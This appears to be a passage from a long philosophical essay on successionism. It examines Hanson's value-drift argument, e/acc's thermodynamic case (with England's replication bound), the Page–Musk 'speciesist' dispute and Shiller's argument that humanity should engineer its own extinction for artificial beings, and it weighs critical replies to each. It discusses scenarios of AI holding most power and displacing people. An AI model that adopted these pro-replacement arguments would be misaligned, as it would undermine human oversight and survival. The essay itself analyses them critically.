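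Much therefore depends on how far human values can drift. *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts an exchange in which the researcher Katja Grace suggests that humans have a core of stable values, such as experiencing happiness, because they are particular biological creatures, whereas AI could have any values. Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. But a person who ranks honour above happiness still feels pain, gets hungry and usually loves their children. Cultural change has so far worked on creatures with these feelings, but developers need not give AI any of them.

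Some people use value drift to support handing over to AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so strange values are not a special drawback of letting AI make the important decisions. The essay compares this with the way each new generation gradually takes over from the last, but it supports a handover only to AIs that meet certain conditions.

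### Carlsmith's reply

Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, meaning that they treat it as an enemy because it is different. Carlsmith answers that some differences are good reasons for fear. Liberal tolerance, he argues, has never required anyone to ignore that a neighbour likes to murder people. He adds that people like Yudkowsky do not treat the fact that AI runs on silicon as a reason to dismiss its welfare.

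Hanson expects AIs to resemble humans because developers will design them for human jobs, and expects laws and incentives to restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for either claim. A system can fit into the economy without having human values, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the military and physical power.

He then supposes that Hanson is right about drift, and that future humans would build a world worthless by our standards. The similarity between the two dangers wouldn't make either acceptable, and anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to exert more control over human values rather than less over AI.

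Hanson's best response is that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us, so perhaps we shouldn't force ours on our successors. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that we hadn't interfered. The better test is whether the Greeks, after careful reflection, would approve of how things turned out. If someone could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would be glad that later generations had abolished it. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with such changes. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after reflection, and their example gives us no reason to expect anything better from our successors.

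Carlsmith still feels uneasy about one generation trying to control the values of all later ones, and thinks Hanson is right to point out the danger. He doesn't want to fix today's opinions forever, which would prevent moral progress. But he distinguishes changing an existing mind from influencing which mind comes into existence. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, diverting it to a button that will create a different person doesn't brainwash anyone.

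This distinction matters more for AI than for humans. Parents and governments can shape children's values only within limits, and trying to stop human values from drifting would probably require censorship or indoctrination. Developers can't avoid shaping an AI's values, because any training they choose will produce some values. Choosing that training carefully doesn't override the wishes of anyone who already exists.

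## Effective accelerationism and the appeal to thermodynamics

Moravec and Hanson ask people to welcome AI because it descends from them. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) argues that people should help intelligence grow because the laws of physics favour it, a reason that would apply whatever the intelligence's ancestry.

The movement began in May 2022 with a post by a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, who described e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could kill everyone. Verdon recalled in an online discussion that e/acc's founders had bonded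 over attacking effective altruists and AI safety, according to diyhpl.us' transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

### The argument of the *Notes*

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave the movement its theory. (Bayeslord is another pseudonymous founder.) Their reasoning has six main steps:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy, or disorder.
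2. Living things do this, and they do more of it by making copies of themselves. Evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence helps living things find energy and other resources. Beyond a certain scale it becomes conscious.
4. Companies and states compete for resources too, and markets direct resources to the useful ones. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence.
5. People should speed this process up, following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.
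6. Most free energy lies far from Earth, and intelligence will need non-biological bodies to reach it. So e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Step 4 comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who described capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society. In a 2026 podcast interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon told Steve Hsu that he is "Landian" in believing that capitalism is literally an AI algorithm. He also uses Land's term "hyperstition" for a belief that helps make itself true. Land associated capitalism's remaking of society with the disintegration of the human species, whereas e/acc's supporters are much more cheerful about it.

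### England's bound

For step 1, the *Notes* cite the physicist Jeremy England, whose work starts from an established relation between heat and irreversibility. If the heat from a microscopic change adds $\Omega$ to the entropy of the surroundings, the change is $e^{\Omega}$ times as likely as its exact reverse.

Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. But the relation they rely on compares the probability of a change with that of its reverse, and their conclusion requires comparing the probabilities of different futures. Petrol is overwhelmingly more likely to burn than exhaust fumes are to turn back into petrol, yet a full tank can sit in a garage for years without burning.

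England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the relation to things that copy themselves. The forward change is the appearance of a new copy, and the reverse is the copy's return to the ingredients it came from. If copies appear at rate $g$ and revert at rate $d$, then

$$\frac{q}{T} + \Delta s \;\ge\; \ln\frac{g}{d}$$

where $q$ is the heat released in making one copy, $T$ is the temperature in units of energy, and $\Delta s$ is the change in internal entropy when the ingredients become a copy. Fast growth and slow decay together make replication harder to reverse, which raises the minimum.

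England considers an RNA molecule that doubles in number every hour. Such RNA takes about four years to break down in water, so the ratio of its growth rate to its decay rate, $g/d$, is about 35,000, which has a natural logarithm of 10.5. The RNA's internal entropy hardly changes, so heat has to supply the whole amount. England calculates that the reaction must release at least about 7 kilocalories per mole, and it actually releases about 10. DNA lasts around 30 million years, which would raise the minimum to 16. The same reaction releases too little heat for DNA to copy itself this way every hour.

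### A minimum for dissipation

Part of England's result supports e/acc's case. If two replicators are otherwise alike, the one that releases more heat has a higher upper limit on its growth rate. England writes that the ability to exploit sources of energy sets a replicator's maximum potential fitness.

Releasing more heat raises the limit on a replicator's growth rate, but it doesn't make the replicator grow faster. Suppose that replicators A and B have the same decay rate $d$ and the same change in internal entropy. A releases 12 units of heat per copy and B releases 20. A can then grow at up to about 163,000 times $d$, and B at up to 485 million times $d$. If A actually grows at 60,000 times $d$ and B at 50,000 times $d$, both are within their limits, and A takes over because selection favours faster growth, regardless of heat. Yet for populations of equal size, copying A releases 28 per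 cent less heat per hour than copying B.

The bacterium *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum heat England calculated. In a 2012 draft, he had put it at less than three times. England was impressed that the bacterium wastes so little, and added that the bound would allow it to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat.

The bound also doesn't favour intelligence. A replicator can lower the minimum heat it must release by being simpler or by wearing out sooner, and England suggests this as one way to win a competition. This would explain how fragile RNA might have beaten DNA early in the history of life. The cheaters in Tierra also did well by being simple, although their advantage had nothing to do with heat.

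Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the inequality doesn't support its usual interpretation because of how it treats decay. In England's derivation, decay means turning back into the exact original ingredients, and no replicator can do this at a fixed rate per copy while also growing at a fixed rate per copy.

If a molecule X makes copies of itself from an ingredient A, the exact reverse of copying requires two X molecules, one of which helps turn the other back into A. Each molecule's chance of being turned back this way rises with the number of other X molecules around it, so the rate per molecule isn't fixed. X might also turn back into A without help. But if X mostly disappeared that way, thermodynamics would require that it also mostly formed without help, and then X would not be a replicator.

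Real replicators usually decay into something other than what they were made from. A dead bacterium doesn't turn back into sugar and oxygen. England used the rate of this breakdown and assumed that true reversal is slower, but Kolchinsky points out that no law guarantees this. With enough of the by-product pyrophosphate in the solution, RNA copying can run backwards at about a minute per letter, whereas England used a figure of four years. Breakdown and replication are also separate processes, so their rates have no general relation. Kolchinsky shows that if $d$ is the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the minimum is only 7.6 units, while England estimates that the bacterium produces about 330 billion.

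This does not discredit England's physics. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's general relation by another method and judged its physical basis to be serious, and Kolchinsky uses the same theoretical framework. But even if Kolchinsky is wrong, a minimum for dissipation does not give e/acc a law that dissipation must increase.

### Variety, disaster and central control

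The *Notes* argue against regulation with a theorem by the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher. In its simplest form, where offspring are exactly like their parents, average fitness rises each generation by

$$\Delta \bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

If half of all companies leave 0.9 successors each and half leave 1.1, average fitness rises by 1 per cent. If the figures are 0.5 and 1.5, it rises by 25 per cent. Verdon concludes that regulation slows progress by making companies more alike.

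The theorem is correct, but fitness here means only success in leaving copies, so more variety can also make harmful traits spread faster. In the simulated market that charged for tokens, for example, selection among varied prompts made the agents much less accurate.

Hsu suggested that Verdon's opponents would accept as much variety as possible if the risk of a disaster for humans stayed low. Verdon replied that they can't have both, because disruptive inventions come from the same rare, unpredictable events as disasters. He compared cautious people to those who keep their savings out of the stock market and never grow richer.

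An investor can survive the failure of one company by owning shares in others, but there is only one humanity. Suppose a gamble doubles a civilisation's wealth nine times in ten and otherwise destroys it. Over ten rounds, its average wealth across all possible outcomes grows about 357-fold, but it has a 65 per cent chance of being destroyed. Some rules, such as a ban on keeping smallpox in private laboratories, do reduce the danger without slowing invention much.

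Verdon has a better argument against central control that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. To stop AI development everywhere, somebody would have to monitor every powerful computer on Earth. Whoever had that authority could dominate everyone else, and the position would attract people who want to do so. Verdon would rather spread AI widely through open-source models, so that no company or state is far ahead of the rest.

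Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to answer this, though countries can make an international agreement without creating a world government, as they did to protect the ozone layer. But Verdon's alternative has a serious weakness, because Hendrycks expects competition among many systems that nobody controls centrally to produce selfish AI. A balance of power might stop any one AI from ruling the world without stopping all the competitors from gradually doing without people.

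### From physics to duty

Step 5 derives an "ought" from an "is". A reader of the *Notes* illustrated the problem with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines to. He tells her that her death is the will of the universe and describes how the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. His claims about the nutrients could all be true without giving him a reason to let her die.

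Verdon answers that physics supplies an objective measure of what is good, whereas pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to persist. He argues that maximising pleasure would lead to drugs, slot machines and addictive videos, and that it would be better to maximise persistence and the capture of free energy directly. He measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use.

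He is probably right that pain evolved as a warning, but pain can be bad even when the warning is useless. A dying patient's pain may no longer warn of anything a doctor can prevent, but it is still a good reason to give morphine. The objection to a life of slot machines is fair, but it relies on a human judgement about what makes a life worthwhile.

Hsu's physical measure also needs such judgements. The Sun has lasted for more than four billion years and releases roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. If energy and persistence were all that mattered, the Sun would be far better than any civilisation. Hsu avoided this result by imagining aliens who look for "non-trivial" uses of energy and ignore natural processes. This distinction seems sensible, but it does not come from thermodynamics.

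Verdon also doesn't keep to one measure. In the same interview he called for maximising free-energy capture, said he was trying to maximise how long civilisation lasts, and described having more intelligence as "the ultimate good". These goals can conflict. A civilisation might last longer by using less energy, and bacteria have existed for billions of years longer than any intelligent species. Physics can't settle which goal to prefer. When Verdon imagined a totalitarian world government controlling everyone through a single AI, he said it would stifle progress, but also that it was "no way to live" and that he would rather die, which is a better objection to tyranny than how much energy it uses.

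Verdon sometimes falls back on the claim that people don't have the power to stop progress. Elsewhere in the interview he says that the world is much easier to steer than people think, and that without e/acc's resistance to regulation there would have been "pretty bad outcomes". If people can change the course of AI that much, they have to decide which course is good, and they can't get the answer from thermodynamics.

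### Whether humans should survive

Verdon and bayeslord write that only "parts of e/acc", including Verdon, are post-humanist. They predict that people will one day see loyalty to the human form much as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. But astronomers disproved that belief by observing the planets, and no observation could show that it doesn't matter whether humans survive.

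Hsu asked Verdon what he would say to people who feel that nothing could compensate them for the end of humanity. Verdon answered that natural selection gives everyone a wish to pass on their own genes and ideas, but that people should also try to see the competition from outside. He described several paths:

- People who stay as they are become less and less fit and die out.
- People rapidly change their own biology, perhaps with guidance from AI.
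- People merge with machines, through wearable devices or brain implants.
- Machines live on their own, with no connection to humans.

He expects all of these to happen and said he was "at peace" with that. He accepts that unmodified humans may disappear, but he doesn't treat this as a goal or call for anyone to be killed. He hopes AI will give people longer and better lives, wants humans and machines to live in symbiosis, and fears that attempts to destroy AI could start a war.

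In the discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender of e/acc considers it a smear to say that the movement would accept murderous AI. According to this defender, Jezos doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. But the fact that an outcome would be bad is no evidence that it won't happen. Under this standard, value also depends on consciousness rather than on people, so if AI systems were conscious, a world with a great many of them and no humans could score higher than the present one.

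The *Notes* add that unconscious "zombie" intelligence is nothing to worry about, because it would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They give no mechanism for this disadvantage, and England's inequality contains no term for consciousness.

Verdon's slogan is "accelerate or die", and he claims that accelerationists have a literal evolutionary advantage. The Amish, whom Hsu jokingly offered as the alternative, are a possible counterexample, because they avoid much modern technology and their population doubles about every twenty years. But they rely on a technologically advanced country to defend them, so a whole nation might not be able to copy them. Accelerating may not save people either, since the company that adopts AI fastest could defeat its rivals and end up employing nobody.

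### Supporters who want AI to serve people

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, as Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) notes. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 also draws on Land, but Andreessen defends technology on the grounds that it makes people richer and happier, and he expects machines to go on working for people. When the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed Verdon in 2023, he told listeners that e/acc's supporters see AI as a great social equaliser, according to a transcript on LZN's Blog (2026). This hope for human society would make little sense if humans were about to disappear.

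Andreessen and Verdon both oppose regulation, but they have different reasons for wanting acceleration. If AI began to displace people, Andreessen's reasons would become reasons to slow down, while Verdon's would still favor acceleration.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that e/acc has amplified successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir. It also reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. This is good evidence of the movement's reach among investors, but much weaker evidence of how many of them want AI to succeed humanity, since a person can adopt the label because they dislike regulation or are interested in a computer chip.

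Even Verdon's posts may not reliably reflect his beliefs. He told interviewers in 2026 that Jezos was an "instrumental character", and that he had taken the position furthest from the prevailing caution because social media rewarded extremes. In one post, quoted in Reason, he described e/acc as building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Some of this was for show, but he repeated the main claims about energy, persistence and non-biological minds at length under his own name.

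### The movement in 2025 and 2026

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, several technology executives supported deregulation in terms close to e/acc's, and one named the movement. By May 2026, Vox was reporting that some of successionism's wealthy backers had close ties to the Trump administration. Verdon told interviewers that year that e/acc had won, "at least for now". He approved of the administration's AI policy so far, though he thought the trend might be reversing.

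He described a victory over regulation, which did not require anyone in government to accept post-humanism. His position on regulation has also softened. He said he once wanted no central control at all, but now thinks some balance is necessary and that some rules for AI might eventually be acceptable. He still prefers no rules until people understand how the technology works.

Verdon now runs Extropic, which designs energy-efficient AI chips, and he acknowledges that this biases his prediction that physics-based computing will come next. He also plans to set out his moral theory in peer-reviewed papers with associates of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Meanwhile, opposition has grown inside the AI industry, as the employees' letter of July 2026 shows.

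## Page, Shiller and the charge of speciesism

Verdon compares loyalty to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made a harsher accusation, calling Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. If Page was right, this preference is a prejudice, like racism.

The word, usually spelled "speciesist", comes from arguments about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Singer argues that if a burn would hurt a pig as much as it would hurt a child, the pig's pain matters just as much.

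### The argument at Musk's party

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), who witnessed the quarrel, describes it in *Life 3.0*. At a party that Musk and his then wife gave in the Napa Valley on 18 July 2015, Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours while a growing group of other guests listened. Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Tegmark writes that Page at times accused Musk of treating some life forms as inferior just because they were silicon-based.

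Other accounts differ in their details. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), also describes the 2015 party. In its version, Page expected humans to merge with machines, and thought many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk sets the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

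Musk's account has become more damning of Page. In 2023 he told Tucker Carlson that his "perception" was that Page did not take AI safety seriously enough (Fortune, 2023). In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he accuses of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. He said OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist" (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). He also testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived (Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, 2026).

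Tegmark and Musk agree about the insult, but the remark about extinction rests on Musk's memory of a conversation more than ten years earlier. He recalled it in a lawsuit where his reasons for founding OpenAI mattered. None of these accounts comes from Page. They are good evidence that he welcomed digital life as the next step, but much weaker evidence that he would have accepted human extinction.

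Page isn't the only one to make this accusation. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told the Wall Street Journal that some AI researchers think people who favour humans over AI have "a reprehensible mind virus". Lanier believes these researchers are few but influential.

According to Tegmark, Page had said at dinner before the quarrel that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. But the charge of speciesism makes sense only if the machines have interests. Rescuing a child from a fire and leaving a calculator behind isn't prejudice, because the calculator has no interests. Even if AI systems do have interests, it doesn't follow that they should replace humanity. Someone can think a pig's pain matters as much as a child's without seeing any reason to breed large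 numbers of happy pigs.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), supplies the missing steps:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including the capacity for love, joy and creativity.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. Evolution shaped humans to survive, not to be happy.
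3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do it, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. The Earth's resources are finite, and they would do more good if people spent them on artificial beings.
5. So once artificial beings can have significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them.

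Shiller endorses extinction, the most complete form of replacement, but does not predict that competition will bring it about. He rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would live in comfort with one another and their artificial progeny. He wouldn't stop anyone from having children. He leaves open whether humanity has an obligation to step aside, calling it only "the good and decent thing" to do.

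Shiller defends the Future Beneficence Principle by comparing it with one that most people accept, that we shouldn't make future generations far worse off for a small gain of our own. Someone might accept this and still deny that we have to make the future better, because harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller answers that this distinction doesn't hold over long periods. Our choices affect who will be born, so a bad choice mostly produces a worse-off population instead of a better-off one, rather than making particular people worse off than they would otherwise have been. If producing the worse-off population is what makes the choice wrong, he sees an equal reason to choose the better-off population when we can.

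### What the arithmetic assumes

Suppose the Earth can support 10 billion humans, each with a lifetime well-being of 60 points out of 100. An artificial being scores 90 and needs a tenth of the resources, so the Earth can support 100 billion of them. The humans' well-being totals 600 billion points per generation and the artificial beings' totals 9,000 billion, which is 15 times as much. A factor of 1.5 comes from better lives and a factor of 10 from the larger population that lower resource use allows.

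| Way of counting | Humans | Artificial beings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally, added up | 600 billion | 9,000 billion |
| Average per life | 60 | 90 |
| Artificial beings count a tenth as much | 600 billion | 900 billion |
| Artificial beings count a twentieth as much | 600 billion | 450 billion |
| Artificial beings have no moral status | 600 billion | 0 |
| Only beings who already exist count | 0 | 0 |

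To argue from the first row to replacement, Shiller must assume that artificial beings have moral status, that their well-being counts as much as ours, and that nothing of value is lost when happier beings take our place. He doesn't strictly need to add up welfare, since the average also favours artificial beings, but adding it up makes the difference so large that a mild preference for humans can't reverse it. The total is still larger for the artificial beings as long as each one gets more than a fifteenth of a human's weight.

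Shiller can't use the size of the gain from replacement to dismiss a heavy loss to present people, because his principle applies only when their loss is comparatively small. But the sum also makes their loss look unimportant. If the last generation's lives lost all their value, that would subtract 600 billion points once, whereas replacement would add 8,400 billion in every later generation.

Shiller's premises may also justify too much. In a footnote, he describes a stronger thesis that he considers about as plausible as his own: people should end all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial beings. He accepts that some readers will reject one of his premises because of his conclusion.

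Shiller himself considers three objections. The first is that imperfections give human lives depth. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections make a life better, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right ones. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that financial stability will mean more to them later. The second objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks that starting from scratch would be easier, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of land and food. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could differ far more from one another than people do, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

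### Beings who don't exist yet

If nobody ever builds Shiller's artificial beings, nobody misses out. Likewise, a couple who decide against having a child haven't wronged the child, because no such child exists. Some philosophers conclude that merely possible people have no claim to exist. In Jan Narveson's version, morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating happy people.

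Shiller's best reply uses the non-identity problem. Suppose people burn coal without restraint, and the world of 2300 is much poorer as a result. Burning the coal also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so hardly anyone alive in 2300 would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the coal hasn't made them worse off. Most people still think burning it is wrong, so they seem to care how well off future people are, whoever those people turn out to be.

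Shiller adds that most large policies have good and bad effects on the far future, and that if only the bad ones counted, we could hardly do anything. This argument is weaker, because a benefit can make up for a harm without giving us a reason to create more beings who would enjoy it. The lives a vaccine saves can justify its rare side effects, but they don't give anyone a duty to have more children to vaccinate.

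Johann Frick takes a middle position in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020). He compares creating people to making promises. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make extra promises just to keep them. Likewise, if we create somebody, we have a reason to make sure their life goes well, but the happiness they would have is no reason to create them. This removes the factor of 10 from the example, because having 100 billion happy beings would be no better than having 10 billion.

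The factor of 1.5 is harder to remove. If people are going to create a new generation anyway, perhaps they should choose the one with the better lives. Shiller cites the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who argues that parents should select the child with the best expected life among those they could have. Few parents follow this rule strictly. A healthy couple usually want a child of their own even if a donor's egg or sperm would give the child slightly better prospects, and most people don't think this is wrong.

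Future humans are merely possible people, so if possible people have no claims on us, future humans have no claim to be brought into existence. If everyone alive today freely decided not to have children, no unborn person could complain. A defender of humanity who takes this view therefore needs some other reason to want it to continue.

### Valuing humanity's survival

Samuel Scheffler finds a reason to care about humanity's survival in the lives of people who already exist. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he considers the situation in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no one else will be born. Scheffler thinks many of us would despair and lose interest in much of what we do. Someone can spend a career on cancer research without expecting to see a cure, because others will continue the work and patients will benefit.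 Without those people, the research would seem pointless.

If Scheffler is right, the end of humanity would greatly harm those who lived through it, and Shiller's principle might not apply. Shiller answers that the last humans needn't despair, since they would have artificial progeny to keep them company. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues more fully that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful. He appeals to the "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after we die. This is a reason to create artificial beings, but not a reason to stop having human children.

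How much comfort these successors could offer would depend on what a person cared about, because only some human projects, in Scheffler's terms, could survive replacement. A mathematician might be happy for artificial minds to extend her theorems. But a cure for cancer would be useless to beings without cells, and a grandmother who wanted her family to continue might not regard these minds as family.

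Frick offers a different reason in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its capacities for things like language, moral thought, art and science. He thinks the right response to this value is to help humanity survive, not to have as many people as possible. Many people value languages in the same way. They want children to keep speaking Welsh, but they don't want as many languages as possible, and they wouldn't replace Welsh with an invented language that was easier to learn.

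Shiller can reply that artificial beings could have every capacity on Frick's list. He doubts that humans have anything valuable that designers couldn't reproduce, apart from being natural, and he thinks treating naturalness as a chief virtue would be ad hoc. But people who value a particular thing for its qualities don't usually want to swap it for something that has more of them. A museum wouldn't burn a Vermeer to make room for a better painting. Frick's view can explain why replacement would be a loss even if the successors were admirable, but not how large the loss would be, so a big enough gain might still outweigh it.

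### Value to whom?

Bernard Williams rejected the idea that people must justify their concern for humanity from a neutral point of view. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he argued that nothing is important from the standpoint of the universe, because the universe has no standpoint. Human beings are more important *to us*, and that is all we need to mean when we put them first. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who come to Earth and conclude that it would be better off without us. If some people felt that their moral principles obliged them to agree, Williams thought the only question left to ask them would be which side they were on.

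Singer replied that people ask that question in wartime to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. His reply is fair, since loyalty doesn't make a cause just. But Williams thought that concern for animals was itself a valuable part of a human outlook, and he didn't conclude that humans may treat other creatures however they like.

The journalist Sigal Samuel makes a similar point in Vox. When successionists describe AI as a more valuable species, she asks "more valuable to whom?", and answers that value is "always value to someone". She accepts that people may look very different in a million years, and isn't trying to keep humanity exactly as it is.

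Samuel's point is a good answer to Page's talk of cosmic evolution and Verdon's "will of the universe". It is weaker against Shiller, because an artificial being's happiness would be valuable to that being. To resist Shiller's conclusion, Samuel would have to add that we have no duty to create beings just so that their lives can be valuable to them. That claim is plausible, but Shiller has already challenged it with the non-identity problem.

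### Partiality without racism

Nina Panickssery defends humanity on more personal grounds. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she concedes that a definition of moral value that required a biological body would be hard to justify, and appeals instead to a preference for her own kind. She wouldn't kill or sterilise her family to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same way about humanity. She expects strangers to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, though not to prefer hers to theirs.

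Panickssery doesn't object to change if it is very gradual and each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. She is content that apes evolved into humans. She considers it a different kind of process if chimps had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and taken over the planet. Some of the example's force comes from the sterilisation, which Shiller would forbid, but many people would feel that the chimps had lost something even if they had all agreed to stop breeding.

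She also describes her preference as hardwired, which explains why she has it but doesn't justify it. One reader answered that he has a hardwired wish to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Another reader said the two cases differ because people can keep a preference for humans without sacrificing their other goals. The first replied that a preference that left no room for sentient AI would sacrifice some of his goals, since he also wants more joy and more varieties of thought in the world.

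Racists also talk about preferring their own kind. Williams thought the two cases differed because racists usually rely on claims about intelligence or character that are false or irrelevant, whereas people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for helping someone. He also noted that humans have only other humans to argue with about ethics. Neither difference does much to defend preferring humans to AI. A racist who openly said he just preferred white people would still be a racist, and AI systems, unlike animals, could ask us for our reasons.

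Partiality is permissible within limits. A mother may spend her savings on her own child's education instead of a stranger's, but she may not take the stranger's kidney when her child needs one. Racism denies people rights or treats their suffering as less important than other people's. A couple who have a human child instead of paying for an artificial one do neither of these things to anybody.

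In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and have hopes and dreams of their own, but he bets that even Page would want humanity to win. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and concludes that the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which species is superior. This is a good argument against replacement by force, but Shiller's version involves no force, so it needs a different answer.

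A harder case is someone who wants white people to have more babies so that they remain a majority. He may not take anything from anyone either. His wish is racist because he thinks less of his non-white neighbours, or wants a country with fewer people like them. Someone can hope that humanity will continue without looking down on anyone.

That defence is strongest while no AI has interests of its own. If some AIs did have interests, a law that let humans have children but forbade AIs to create successors would need a better justification than "they aren't our kind". Hendrycks's fear of what unsupervised copying would select for could be one. But partiality alone wouldn't justify ignoring the AIs' suffering, any more than love for one's own children justifies cruelty to other people's children.

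People can also love those who are not their biological kin, as adoptive parents do. One of Panickssery's readers suggested that humans might feel for artificial beings what they feel for grandchildren, though he would want to meet them before accepting them as successors. If people did come to love them, they would have a reason to share the world with them but not to give it up, just as parents who adopt a child don't usually send their other children away.

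### Sharing the world

Shiller describes a choice between continuing to fill the world with humans and giving its resources to artificial beings. In the numerical example, people could also keep a tenth of the resources and give up the rest. The world would then support 1 billion humans and 90 billion artificial beings. Their total well-being would be 8,160 billion points, about 91 per cent of the total under full replacement. If only 10 million humans remained, the total would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent below that of full replacement.

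If only total well-being matters, even this small loss counts against sharing. Every human uses resources that could support ten happier beings, so the ideal number of humans would be zero. But anyone who thinks humanity's survival has modest value in itself should prefer to share. Shiller partly accepts this when he allows a token human population for the sake of diversity, and to that extent he gives up the case for extinction. However, a few small human communities in a world run by AI would still have lost control of their future, which is another form of replacement.

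The case for sharing gets stronger if artificial beings can live in space. The Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so these beings could leave the whole planet to humans and give up almost nothing. One of Panickssery's readers proposed giving people with ordinary human values everything within a billion light years and leaving the rest to those who want to maximise value impartially.

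Another reader objected that dividing up territory can't settle some disagreements. Someone who cares about animals won't accept factory farms in one part of the universe just because vegans live in another. Likewise, people who believed that artificial minds could suffer wouldn't accept an arrangement that let their neighbours mistreat those minds. Sharing the universe would therefore require some common rules as well as separate places to live.

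It would also require the stronger party to keep the agreement. Musk asked Page why he was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and anyone who proposes sharing the world with digital life has to answer the same question.

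## Whether selection would produce a successor worth having

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur and podcaster, doesn't share Page's confidence that digital life would turn out well. He expects AI to replace humanity eventually, but would welcome this only if the AI were what he calls a "worthy successor". Other supporters of replacement attach conditions too. The Forethought essay on morally reflective AIs argues that people should mainly fear the wrong kind of handoff, not handoffs in general. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* concedes that many versions of successionism are obviously bad, but thinks it illegitimate to rule out all of them.

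If someone endorses replacement by AI only on the condition that the successor is worth having, predictions about selection bear on that endorsement. Evidence about which traits competition favours could show that the winning AI would fail the condition.

### Faggella's worthy successor

TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes part of Faggella's definition of a worthy successor. Such an entity has more capability and intelligence than all of humanity, is better able to survive, and has more moral value as a result. In his own essay, Faggella adds the test that you would gladly prefer that this entity, and not humanity, determine the future of life.

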